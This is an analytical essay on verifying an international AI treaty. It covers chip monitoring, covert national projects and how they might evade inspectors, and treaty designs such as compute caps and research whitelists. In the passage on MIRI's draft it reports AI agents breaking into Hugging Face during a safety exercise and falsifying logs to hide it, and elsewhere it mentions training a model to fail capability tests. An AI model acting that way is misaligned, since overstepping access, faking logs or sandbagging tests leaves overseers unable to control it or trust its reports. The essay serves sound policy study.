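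Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips can communicate. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge numerical updates, while chips that answer customers mostly send text. At one byte per parameter, an update for a trillion-parameter model is about a terabyte, which would take 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes per second. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could impose such limits with minor changes to existing equipment. However, researchers are finding ways to train models with less communication, so the limits might have to become stricter over time.

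Measuring the chips' electricity use would be less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this alone could expose a state that was trying to disguise its work.

Inspectors could also review the code for any large training run to check that it uses no new methods, which Scher considers especially valuable. A project that had secretly invented a better algorithm then couldn't use it on monitored chips, though it could still use it on hidden ones.

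Many of these tools aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research, although inspectors with more physical access could often do without the advanced technology. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander expects the plan's monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. Alexander is a blogger who wrote some of the scenario and has recommended grants to organisations working on the technology, so his estimate may be optimistic. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan reports that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

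Alexander calls the proposed agreement "trustless", meaning that neither side would have to rely on the other's good faith. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both sides would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. He is right, though the same is true of every verified treaty. An agreement can still be worth having if cheating would require several of these things to fail at once.

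### Insiders who might talk

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at finding secret projects. He suggests large rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 500 people know and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If only 50 know, the chance is 22%. These numbers are invented, and a government would pick people it considered loyal. Biopreparat hid its scale for more than a decade, even though a huge number of people must have known something about it.

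Inspectors could also interview AI researchers, just as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at chemical plants. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if many of the best ones stopped publishing or changed jobs. Polygraph tests, which the CIA requires for its staff, might help a little, but scientists haven't established that they work as a screening tool.

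A covert project would be harder to detect as AI takes over more of the research, because it would need fewer people, and AI systems are easy to copy and don't defect. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. It also wouldn't affect a system that a government had secretly trained to obey.

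### How many chips could stay hidden?

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the AI Futures Project, quotes a more precise estimate from the scenario's supplement on covert projects. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China and the United States carry out their plans competently. The forecasters give an 80% chance that China could then hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". One of the scenario's authors puts the median at roughly 0.5%, and thinks a secret American project could probably hide about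 as much.

All of these figures are judgements. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. An 80% interval also leaves a 20% chance that the true number of hidden chips falls outside it, presumably split between higher and lower. "Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard, so the United States might strongly suspect a project that counts as hidden in these estimates.

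One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029. The supplement's median, according to the reader who quoted it, is three times as large (1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of detection), so the project in this branch is not a worst case.

The smuggling estimates suggest that the covert project in the scenario could realistically have 500,000 H100e. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, which is more than the project has. Because the world's compute would have grown so much, those chips would be only 0.33% of the total in 2029. However, some of them would have failed by then, and many would be in commercial data centres that inspectors could find.

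### What could 500,000 chips do?

The AI Futures Project assumes that about half of the world's 200 million H100e, or 100 million, would be doing AI research and development. The covert project would have 500,000, or 1/200 as many. If the work depended only on compute, a job that took the declared chips a month would take the hidden ones 200 months, or about 17 years. With an algorithm ten times more efficient, the hidden chips would take 20 months.

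Repeating the calculation with other numbers of hidden chips shows how much the result depends on that estimate. The numbers below range from 0.1% to 1.4% of 200 million.

| Hidden H100e | Time for a one-month job at equal efficiency | With a tenfold better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 42 years | 4 years |
| 500,000 | 17 years | 20 months |
| 1.5 million | 5.6 years | 7 months |
| 2.8 million | 3 years | Under 4 months |

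Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects a hidden military AI project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. One reader was baffled that the last year of work would take a covert project so long, since the scenario's agreement takes full effect only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. One author replied that compute drives progress and the project would have far less of it.

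That reply is reasonable, but it depends on how closely research speed follows compute. If speed were proportional to compute, a project with 500,000 H100e would take 200 years to do what 100 million H100e could do in one. But extra compute, like extra researchers, probably brings diminishing returns. If speed rose only with the square root of compute, the same work would take the project about 14 years. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much frontier research is limited by compute, and that studies disagree.

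A long project is also easier to find. If other countries had a 10% chance of discovering it each year, it would have an 84% chance of staying hidden for 20 months but only about a 17% chance of staying hidden for 17 years. A long project would also need replacement chips. One commenter on the scenario thinks most AI chips fail after about five years, and a project would struggle to replace them if inspectors were watching every factory.

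A covert project would only have to get ahead of declared projects that the agreement was holding back, not match the pace of an unrestricted race. A stolen model could give it a head start, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. But the project would still have to turn a lead in AI into a military advantage, which could take years if that required new hardware.

The scenario gives the covert project in its example a less than 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. One of its authors puts the overall risk higher, at around 20% in the first ten years of Plan A. His figure includes cases in which a covert project is on course to overtake the declared ones and forces the other side to react. He thinks the agreement is more likely to break down in some other way.

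A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain from cheating even if its secret project never won, because the agreement would still slow the United States down. This is a good reason not to assume that China wouldn't cheat just because its secret project would be unlikely to win. But the agreement would also slow China's declared projects, and if China were caught cheating, the United States could stop holding back.

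### How much progress would leak?

A covert project could also use what the declared projects learned. One of the scenario's authors estimated how much of that progress would leak under each of three rules about openness.

Under "total research transparency", the version in Plan A, companies publish all their training code and algorithms but keep their models and some data secret. Under "filtered transparency", selected auditors and researchers see this information while living in long-term isolation, and pass on only the safety findings that governments have agreed to share. Under "algorithmic security", the auditors and researchers can send out almost nothing.

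| Rule | Algorithms and data leaked | Models leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

He assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training with more compute, which a thief can obtain only by taking the finished model. The total is therefore the average of the first two columns. For total research transparency, that is half of 67% plus half of 10%, or about 38%. (His own table labels the first column as the share "defended", but the totals only make sense if it is the share that leaks.)

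The estimates for models may be too optimistic. Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. If half the models leaked instead of a tenth, the total under full transparency would rise from 38% to about 58%. Plan A provides for much stronger security than companies have today, but that security would have to work for years against some of the world's best spies.

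The AI Futures Project wants declared projects to improve mainly by using more compute, with strict limits on new algorithms, because a covert project could copy a published algorithm but could not match a hundred million monitored chips. The agreement would then have to restrict research effectively, and limits on research are much harder to verify than the number of chips.

### A method that needs little compute

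All the estimates so far assume that advanced AI will keep needing a lot of compute. The main objection is that someone might discover a method that doesn't. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects progress towards human-level AI to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. He thinks that once they find the right approach, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence.

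A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that a human brain does about a million billion operations per second, roughly as many as one H100. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but if this one is even close, 500,000 H100e would be enough hardware for hundreds of thousands of human-level minds, and the covert project would be limited by its algorithms rather than its chips.

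Small experiments have already produced many useful ideas. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, or around 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could do in about a day and a half at full speed. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

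A new kind of hardware could have a similar effect. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects analogue computers, which calculate directly with physical processes, to become millions of times more efficient than today's chips and to start spreading between 2030 and 2035. That is a bold prediction based on laboratory examples, but an agreement that counted only conventional AI chips would miss such machines.

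In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors answered a similar question about brain-like AI. He said that sudden improvements in AI design that need much less compute than the leading systems use have been rare, though people have long been free to look for them. He would worry more if someone showed that Plan A would greatly increase the effort put into finding them.

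Some evidence supports his view. Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations vary with scale. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimates that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. A covert project could think of such improvements with a few chips, but it would need many more to test and benefit from them.

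But Plan A might increase the effort in the way the author asks about. According to Alexander, it would eventually put billions of AI systems, each as able as a top human genius, to work on making AI safe. They would work in monitored data centres, under rules against dangerous research. But they would still be studying how AI works, and some of what they learned might also make AI more efficient. The past record comes from a few decades of mostly human research, so we can't use it to judge how rare such discoveries would be in that world. But an unrestricted race would put AI systems to work on the same problem with fewer limits, so the agreement could still make the discovery less likely in any given year.

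The scenario acknowledges that a new approach, once discovered, would go straight to any covert projects and that nobody could take it back. Some critics would ban researchers from publishing such ideas. A ban might keep the ideas from small groups, but if American and Chinese officials were watching each other's laboratories, both governments would still learn of them and could secretly use them.

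Alexander says that verified agreements would become impossible once university-grade hardware was enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. Before that point, the side with more compute would still have an advantage. If a covert project used an algorithm 200 times more efficient, its 500,000 H100e could do as much as 100 million do today. But a rival that had the same algorithm and knew about the project could lift its own limits and use 200 times as many chips. That would help only if the rival found out in time and the first dangerous system didn't decide the outcome by itself.

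## Should unforeseen breakthroughs or identified routes weigh more in deciding on an agreement?

Critics of an AI agreement can object that a rival will hide chips or that it will invent something nobody has foreseen. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, make the more familiar objection. They think China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They argue that American companies would more or less obey the rules because the law would be enforced against them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They compare this with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union.

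They state China's intentions with more confidence than outsiders can have. Even if they are right, inspections offer some protection against hidden chips but little against a weapon nobody has thought of. Some people think the unforeseen weapon should count for more because nobody can limit it, while others think it should count for less because nobody can show that it exists.

### A black ball in the urn

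In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided one so far through luck, and he points out that a technology cannot be uninvented.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are involved, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. By devastation he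 means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was more sceptical that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way, and warned about relying too heavily on governance.

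In "safe first strike", one of Bostrom's imaginary cases, the Cold War takes place in a world where submarines were easy to track, each nuclear explosion destroyed other nuclear weapons over a wider area, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Neither superpower could then have kept a second-strike capability. Whichever struck first would have survived relatively unharmed, or at least might have believed it would, so fear alone could have started a war.

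The case of submarine tracking is weak evidence about weapons that analysts haven't listed, because most analysts already put submarine tracking near the top of their lists. Only the method of tracking might surprise them.

Bostrom's argument also gives little support to a government that prefers no agreement. He thinks stopping technological development has only limited promise, and that a general solution would need far stronger policing and global governance than exist today. An arms-control treaty falls well short of that, but refusing one leaves the world in the condition he considers dangerous.

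### Why a secret lead is tempting

Someone who accepts that a black ball is possible might compare expected losses. Suppose hidden chips have a 20% chance of causing a loss of 10, and an unforeseen weapon has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000. The expected losses are 2 and 100, so the unforeseen weapon matters 50 times as much.

An agreement might also make a secret lead more valuable. In a race, the leader has competitors close behind it, but if everyone else has stopped, even slow progress opens a gap. A hidden project moving at a fourteenth of the race's pace would gain on its rivals each year by nearly a month of progress at that pace.

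RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) models the temptation to break an agreement as a repeated game. In each period until artificial general intelligence arrives, two states choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that expects to suffer from any catastrophe it causes has some reason not to cheat, but one that only wants to reach AGI first will be deterred only if the other state can detect its cheating.

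RAND also finds that verification deters cheating less when both sides think the race is nearly over, because little time remains to punish a cheater. Suppose that secretly reaching the goal first is worth 20 to a state and that its rival can impose a punishment of 5 a year. With ten years left, a state that is caught immediately loses 50, so cheating isn't worthwhile. With two years left, it loses only 10, so cheating is worthwhile even if it is caught.

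Fear of the technology might reduce the temptation. Scher argued in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its opponents, while a superintelligence that its makers couldn't control would kill them along with everyone else. This would deter only leaders who believed it, and even they might support a strict limit and then hope to gain an advantage by going slightly over it. Fear of losing control also offers no protection against a weapon designed by an AI system that does what its owners want.

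### The danger exists without a treaty too

The loss of 10,000 in the example should be counted both with and without an agreement, because a rival could invent the weapon in either case. If the chance of suffering the loss is 1% with an agreement and 2% without one, the agreement is safer, whether the loss is 10,000 or a million. A very large loss is a good reason to care about small differences in probability, but a government still has to work out whether signing raises or lowers the probability.

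Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) objects more broadly to this kind of calculation. It argues that almost any sacrifice seems acceptable when the alternative is human extinction, although an outcome's severity is little evidence of its likelihood. The article recommends following the example of the Manhattan Project's scientists, who wondered in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it.

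Bostrom tells the same story, then a less reassuring one. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to release 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute. The bomb poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. So experts' calculations can be badly wrong even for a known device.

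Governments haven't demanded the strictest checks on whatever could do the most harm. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 agreements and found only a partial link between how dangerous a weapon is and how strong its verification is.

### Planning for the worst case

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, nuclear weapons analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon (2026) advise people working on AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking. They accept that this is hard. The more damage a technology could do, the harder it is for governments to ignore the worst outcomes. American planners, for example, never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike.

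A government can't decide whether to sign an agreement by considering only the worst unforeseen weapon its rival could invent. No agreement could guarantee protection against that weapon, because someone can always imagine one that inspectors wouldn't recognise. Staying out wouldn't guarantee protection either, so the government has to judge probabilities, however roughly.

Worst cases are also politically convenient. Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, warns in War on the Rocks that opponents can treat any evasion they can imagine as proof that a whole agreement is unverifiable. He accepts that some objections will expose real defects. But no engineer could test an objection based on an unknown weapon or fix the problem it raises, so the objection would count equally against a careful agreement and a careless one.

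### Can anyone expect to win?

Refusing an agreement because of unforeseen breakthroughs makes most sense for a country that expects to make them itself. The engineer Eric Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, argues that no country can be confident of this. Experts disagree about what AI can do now, let alone in a few years, and AI that speeds up its own development makes sudden jumps more likely. Countries don't know what their rivals have already stolen. The Volt Typhoon hacking operation had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Systems that work well in a laboratory may also fail against an enemy trying to defeat them.

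Drexler thinks that becoming confident about who will win could be worse than remaining uncertain, because a nuclear-armed state that expected to lose might take extreme measures. One he mentions is detonating a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere off an enemy's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres inland. Because the pulse would not directly harm anyone, the attacker might gamble on a limited response.

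*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the assumptions used to argue for racing. People who want to race to superintelligence assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, which would take a very fast jump in capability, large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. But if this were true and governments knew it, a country that was behind would have good reason to attack the leader's project before it was finished. The leader would also be most likely to lose control of its own AI during such a jump.

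Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back and would race only if it expected the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. Which dilemma they face depends on whether a country that secretly won the race could benefit from winning. If the winner would probably lose control of its AI or provoke a war, both countries are better off holding back. If it could secretly acquire a weapon it could control, they again face the temptation that RAND describes. Daley adds in *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, that a leader expecting a lasting monopoly would have no reason to accept monitoring.

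Drexler argues that uncertainty favors cooperation, but a government that doubts it would win may still race because it fears losing. RAND finds that restraint can fail even when both sides would prefer it, if one doubts that the other will open its AI industry to verification. Drexler also says nobody knows how important compute is, since new algorithms have repeatedly reduced the amount needed. That uncertainty makes a race harder to win, but it also makes an agreement based on counting chips less reliable.

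### A model with invented numbers

A small model can show when signing would increase the danger from unforeseen weapons. All its inputs are invented, so only the comparison between cases means anything. The yearly danger to a country is:

chance that its rival makes a breakthrough × chance that the country fails to counter it

Suppose that in an unrestricted race, the rival has a 2% chance each year of making a decisive breakthrough, and the country has a 20% chance of failing to counter it. The risk of a breakthrough that the country fails to counter is then 2% × 20%, or 0.4% a year.

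Suppose both countries sign an agreement, the rival secretly keeps 0.5% of the compute it would have used in a race, and the chance of a breakthrough is proportional to the square root of compute. The square root of 0.005 is about 0.071, so the rival's chance falls from 2% to 0.14%. Countering the breakthrough would probably be harder, because the country's own research has slowed and it may not be expecting one, so the chance of failure rises to 0.5. The danger is then about 0.07% a year.

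But if the breakthrough doesn't need any restricted compute, the rival's chance stays at 2% and the danger is 2% × 0.5, or 1% a year.

| Case | Rival's yearly chance of a breakthrough | Chance of failing to counter it | Yearly danger | Danger over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2% | 0.2 | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| Agreement, breakthrough depends on compute | 0.14% | 0.5 | 0.07% | 1.4% |
| Agreement, breakthrough needs no restricted compute | 2% | 0.5 | 1% | 18% |
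| Same, but defensive research continues as before | 2% | 0.2 | 0.4% | 7.7% |

With these inputs, the agreement makes the country more than five times safer in one case and two and a half times less safe in another. The result depends on whether inventing the weapon requires what the agreement limits. Similarly, a test ban could hold back unknown nuclear weapons only if they needed large tests.

Defensive research matters most when the agreement fails to slow the rival. If the country can counter surprises as well as it could in a race, the agreement does no harm even when the breakthrough needs no restricted compute. Defence matters much less if the breakthrough depends on restricted compute, because even a country that could never counter it would then face a danger of only 0.14% a year, about a third of the danger in a race.

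Nobody knows which case applies, so a government would have to consider a mixture. If a share x of the rival's chance comes from breakthroughs that need no restricted compute, the yearly danger under the agreement is x × 1% + (1 − x) × 0.07%. This equals the 0.4% danger of a race when x is about 35%. A government that believed these inputs should sign if it thought x was less than about a third.

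### How much depends on the square root?

The square root is the model's least secure assumption. Nobody seems to have measured how the chance of a military breakthrough varies with compute, and it is hard to see how anyone could. But one can still check how much the result changes under other assumptions.

| How the chance varies with compute | Rival's yearly chance under the agreement | Yearly danger |
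|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| Square root | 0.14% | 0.07% |
| Fourth root | 0.53% | 0.27% |
| Tenth root | 1.2% | 0.59% |
| Not at all | 2% | 1% |

If the chance of a breakthrough scales with roughly the sixth root of compute, a 200-fold cut in compute reduces that chance by only 60%, and the agreement and the race are equally dangerous. Signing is the worse choice only if compute matters even less than that.

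MacAskill and Moorhouse's economic model of research suggests an exponent of about 0.53, close to the 0.5 of a square root. That figure is their exponent of 0.75 for research effort multiplied by the 70% share they gave to thinking. It only mildly supports a square root, because they chose those values to describe the average pace of technology, and the odds of finding one particular weapon could behave quite differently.

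For example, a discovery might require a training run of some minimum size. If that minimum is very large, a hidden project with too few chips can't make the discovery, however long it works. If it is small, the hidden project can make the discovery about as easily as an open one. A smooth curve relating chips to the chance of discovery would be wrong in both cases, though it might be a fair average if nobody knew the minimum.

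Better algorithms could also let a hidden project do more with its chips. Daley points out that they could let a training run stay within an agreed limit and still produce what the limit was meant to prevent. If the hidden project alone had an algorithm ten times more efficient, its 0.5% of compute would be equivalent to 5%, and the danger would rise to 0.22% a year. A 32-fold improvement would make the agreement as dangerous as the race. This comparison somewhat overstates the agreement's relative danger, because such improvements would also spread in a race and raise its 2% yearly danger.

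A rival with few chips has more reason to look for efficient methods. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025) notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and that China might end up working on new designs that need less compute. Delaney mentions this as a way China could be taken by surprise if the American approach worked, but the Chinese designs could also work and surprise the United States.

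The curve is also wrong to fall to zero as compute does, because human scientists would keep making discoveries without any restricted AI, as they did with nerve agents and nuclear fission. If human scientists account for 0.2 percentage points of the rival's 2% chance, and AI for the rest, the rival's chance under the agreement would be about 0.33%. The danger would be 0.16% a year, which is twice the earlier figure but still less than half the danger of a race.

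The prospect of AI soon inventing astonishing weapons is a reason to oppose a limit on compute only if AI will make such breakthroughs far more likely and will need hardly any compute to do so. If AI makes little difference, the danger from surprises is about what it was in the past, when governments signed many agreements anyway. If AI makes breakthroughs much more likely, most of the danger comes from AI, and limiting its compute should help unless it needs hardly any. Both conditions could turn out to be true, but that is a much narrower claim than that nobody can foresee every weapon.

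### Adding the identified routes

The same kind of calculation, again with invented inputs, works for a covert AI project. Suppose that under an agreement the rival has a 10% chance each year of running such a project, inspectors have a 30% chance of missing it until too late, and a missed project has a 10% chance of giving the rival a decisive lead. The chance of the rival gaining that lead is then 0.3% a year. Without an agreement, the rival could seek the same lead openly with all its chips. If it had a 3% chance each year of getting far enough to gain a decisive lead unless the country responded, and the country had a 20% chance of failing to respond, the danger would be 0.6% a year.

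| Yearly danger | Race | Agreement, breakthrough depends on compute | Agreement, breakthrough needs no restricted compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified routes | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Unforeseen breakthroughs | 0.4% | 0.07% | 1% |
| Total | 1% | 0.37% | 1.3% |

In the middle column, the remaining danger comes mostly from identified routes, so better inspections would help most. If inspectors missed 90% of covert projects instead of 30%, the total would rise to 0.97% and the agreement would be hardly any safer than the race. In the last column, even perfect inspections would reduce the total only to 1%, the same as in the race, so the country would do better to spend its money on defensive research.

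This favours giving more weight to identified routes when a government decides whether to sign, unless it has a particular reason to think breakthroughs won't need much compute. Inspectors and intelligence agencies can find out how well they detect hidden chips and get better at it. A government can't learn much about the 2%, which is the same if it stays out of the agreement. The possibility of an unforeseen weapon should still weigh heavily if the agreement would also stop the research needed to respond to one.

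The race column probably understates the danger because it leaves out attacks meant to stop a rival from winning. Delaney put a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would respond with sabotage or attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. He multiplied these to get about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks would slow AI development. The same numbers imply about a 17% chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but any danger of that size would far outweigh the differences between the columns.

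## How should an AI agreement be designed when the dangerous result cannot be named?

Drafters can hold back a weapon they can't name by limiting something its inventors would need, as a test ban limits large explosions. For AI, they could limit compute, research into new methods, the measured abilities of AI systems, or weapons and how armed forces deploy them. Each limit would cover some unforeseen technologies but not others.

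In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose restricting compute and research. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they expect it to lead to human extinction. Unforeseen weapons are a secondary concern for them, though they expect superintelligence to make whole new classes of dangerous technology possible. They admit that the political will for their draft doesn't exist yet and that its numbers are guesses.

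### Capping compute

The MIRI draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in separate buildings would count as one cluster if a fast enough connection joined them. The draft credits each H100 with 990 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them at full speed would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where the approval process applies, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the outright ban applies. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore skip the approval process quite easily, but would need much longer to break the ban.

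A compute cap doesn't depend on anyone predicting what a model would invent. If only an AI model larger than the cap allows could help invent a weapon, the cap blocks that weapon, whether it is a sensor, a poison or a way to break codes.

But the cap does not cover anything that scientists could invent with existing models, which the draft lets people keep using to preserve their economic benefits. Scher and colleagues warn that if someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well, which would be more invasive. Models have become more capable since they wrote that. In 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The incident was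 far smaller than the catastrophe MIRI fears, but it suggests that a cap on new training signed today would still leave models with some worrying abilities in use.

### Thresholds that fall

Compute caps also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a small unmonitored cluster would soon be enough to train a model as capable as one at the draft's limit today.

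| Years after signing | Compute needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 days |

After a little over four years, training that model would take less than 10²² FLOP, so its makers wouldn't need anyone's approval.

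Governments could lower the thresholds threefold each year too. This would work for a while, but the limit of 16 H100s would shrink to a single chip after about two and a half years, and governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. If they could slow the improvement in algorithms to 1.3-fold a year, the limit would take more than ten years to shrink that far. This is the main reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as compute.

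If both governments must approve each reduction, either can block one that would hurt its own companies. Drafters could instead schedule the reductions in advance and require both governments to agree before cancelling one. A fixed schedule would still be too slow for a sudden advance. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

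### Restricting research

Under the MIRI draft, countries would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could use only methods on a whitelist.

A whitelist of training methods would make any new method illegal in the runs it covers until someone approved it. This would avoid the problem with the Treaty of Versailles, which left rockets legal because nobody had listed them. The whitelist also reveals less than a list of banned methods, which cheats might use to decide what to try. However, harmless improvements would have to wait for approval too.

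The draft also removes the need to prove intent. If developers exceed its limits without authorisation, other countries may assume that they are trying to build superintelligence. The draft defines AI broadly because Scher and colleagues worry that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to look for kinds of AI it didn't cover. They concede that the definition might be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers.

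Research limits could cover weapons that depend on a better algorithm, including one that needs few chips, but not a physicist's use of an existing model to design a new sensor. They are also much harder to verify than chip counts, and the whitelist doesn't cover runs too small to need approval. Scher and colleagues accept that an alternative to today's methods would probably need far less compute, and that their agreement would no longer work if such an alternative succeeded.

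### Testing capabilities

Governments could instead place no limits on training, test the models companies produce, and restrict any that do too well at, say, hacking or AI research. This would leave large but harmless models unrestricted. It would also catch a declared model that became dangerous through a clever algorithm rather than a huge training run.

Testers can measure only the abilities they think of. Tests of general skills, such as planning experiments, might give warning of many different inventions, but they wouldn't show which ones. A government could also train a model to fail the tests, or keep its best model secret.

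Another difficulty is that a dangerous model already exists by the time anyone tests it. Scher and colleagues want to stop well before that point, because researchers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Even a good test can go out of date. In one episode of the *AI 2040* scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on "continual learning", which would let a model keep learning on the job. A test before release would then be weak evidence of what the model could do a year later.

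### Restricting weapons and their use

Weapons rules can also cover future designs if they define a weapon by what it does. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can select and attack targets without human intervention, whatever they look like. A ban on such systems would also apply to ones not yet designed.

Limits on deployment would miss most of the surprises that worry nuclear planners. A new submarine detector doesn't attack anything, and a person can still give the order to fire. Codebreaking software isn't a weapon in the usual sense, and outsiders wouldn't see it in use. These limits work best as a last check on large physical weapons, because factories and sea trials are hard to hide.

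| What the agreement restricts | Unforeseen technologies it could catch | Unforeseen technologies it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Anything that only a larger AI model could help invent | Inventions by people, by existing models, or by methods that need few chips |
| AI research | Anything that needs a better algorithm or a new kind of AI | Inventions in other sciences that use AI as it is |
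| Measured capabilities | Anything that needs an ability testers can measure | Abilities nobody tests for, and models nobody declares |
| Weapons and their deployment | Weapons with a banned feature, such as choosing their own targets | Sensors, codebreaking, and weapons that people still control |

A government mainly worried about weapons it can't name should put most of its effort into limiting compute and research. These limits also sacrifice the most benefits, since the same models and algorithms could lead to new medicines.

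### What inspectors would learn along the way

Any of these limits would need inspectors, who would learn more than whether a state was complying. Daley's article in War on the Rocks draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but it may also see weaknesses it could exploit in a later war. This problem is worst when satellites can't show whether the rival is complying and a single building houses both permitted and forbidden work.

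Vaynman and Tristan Volpe trace part of the difficulty to the technology. Missile silos are large, immobile and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to any of them.

Daley places AI somewhere between missile silos and fermenters. A big data centre is easy to recognise, but its chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Inspectors checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

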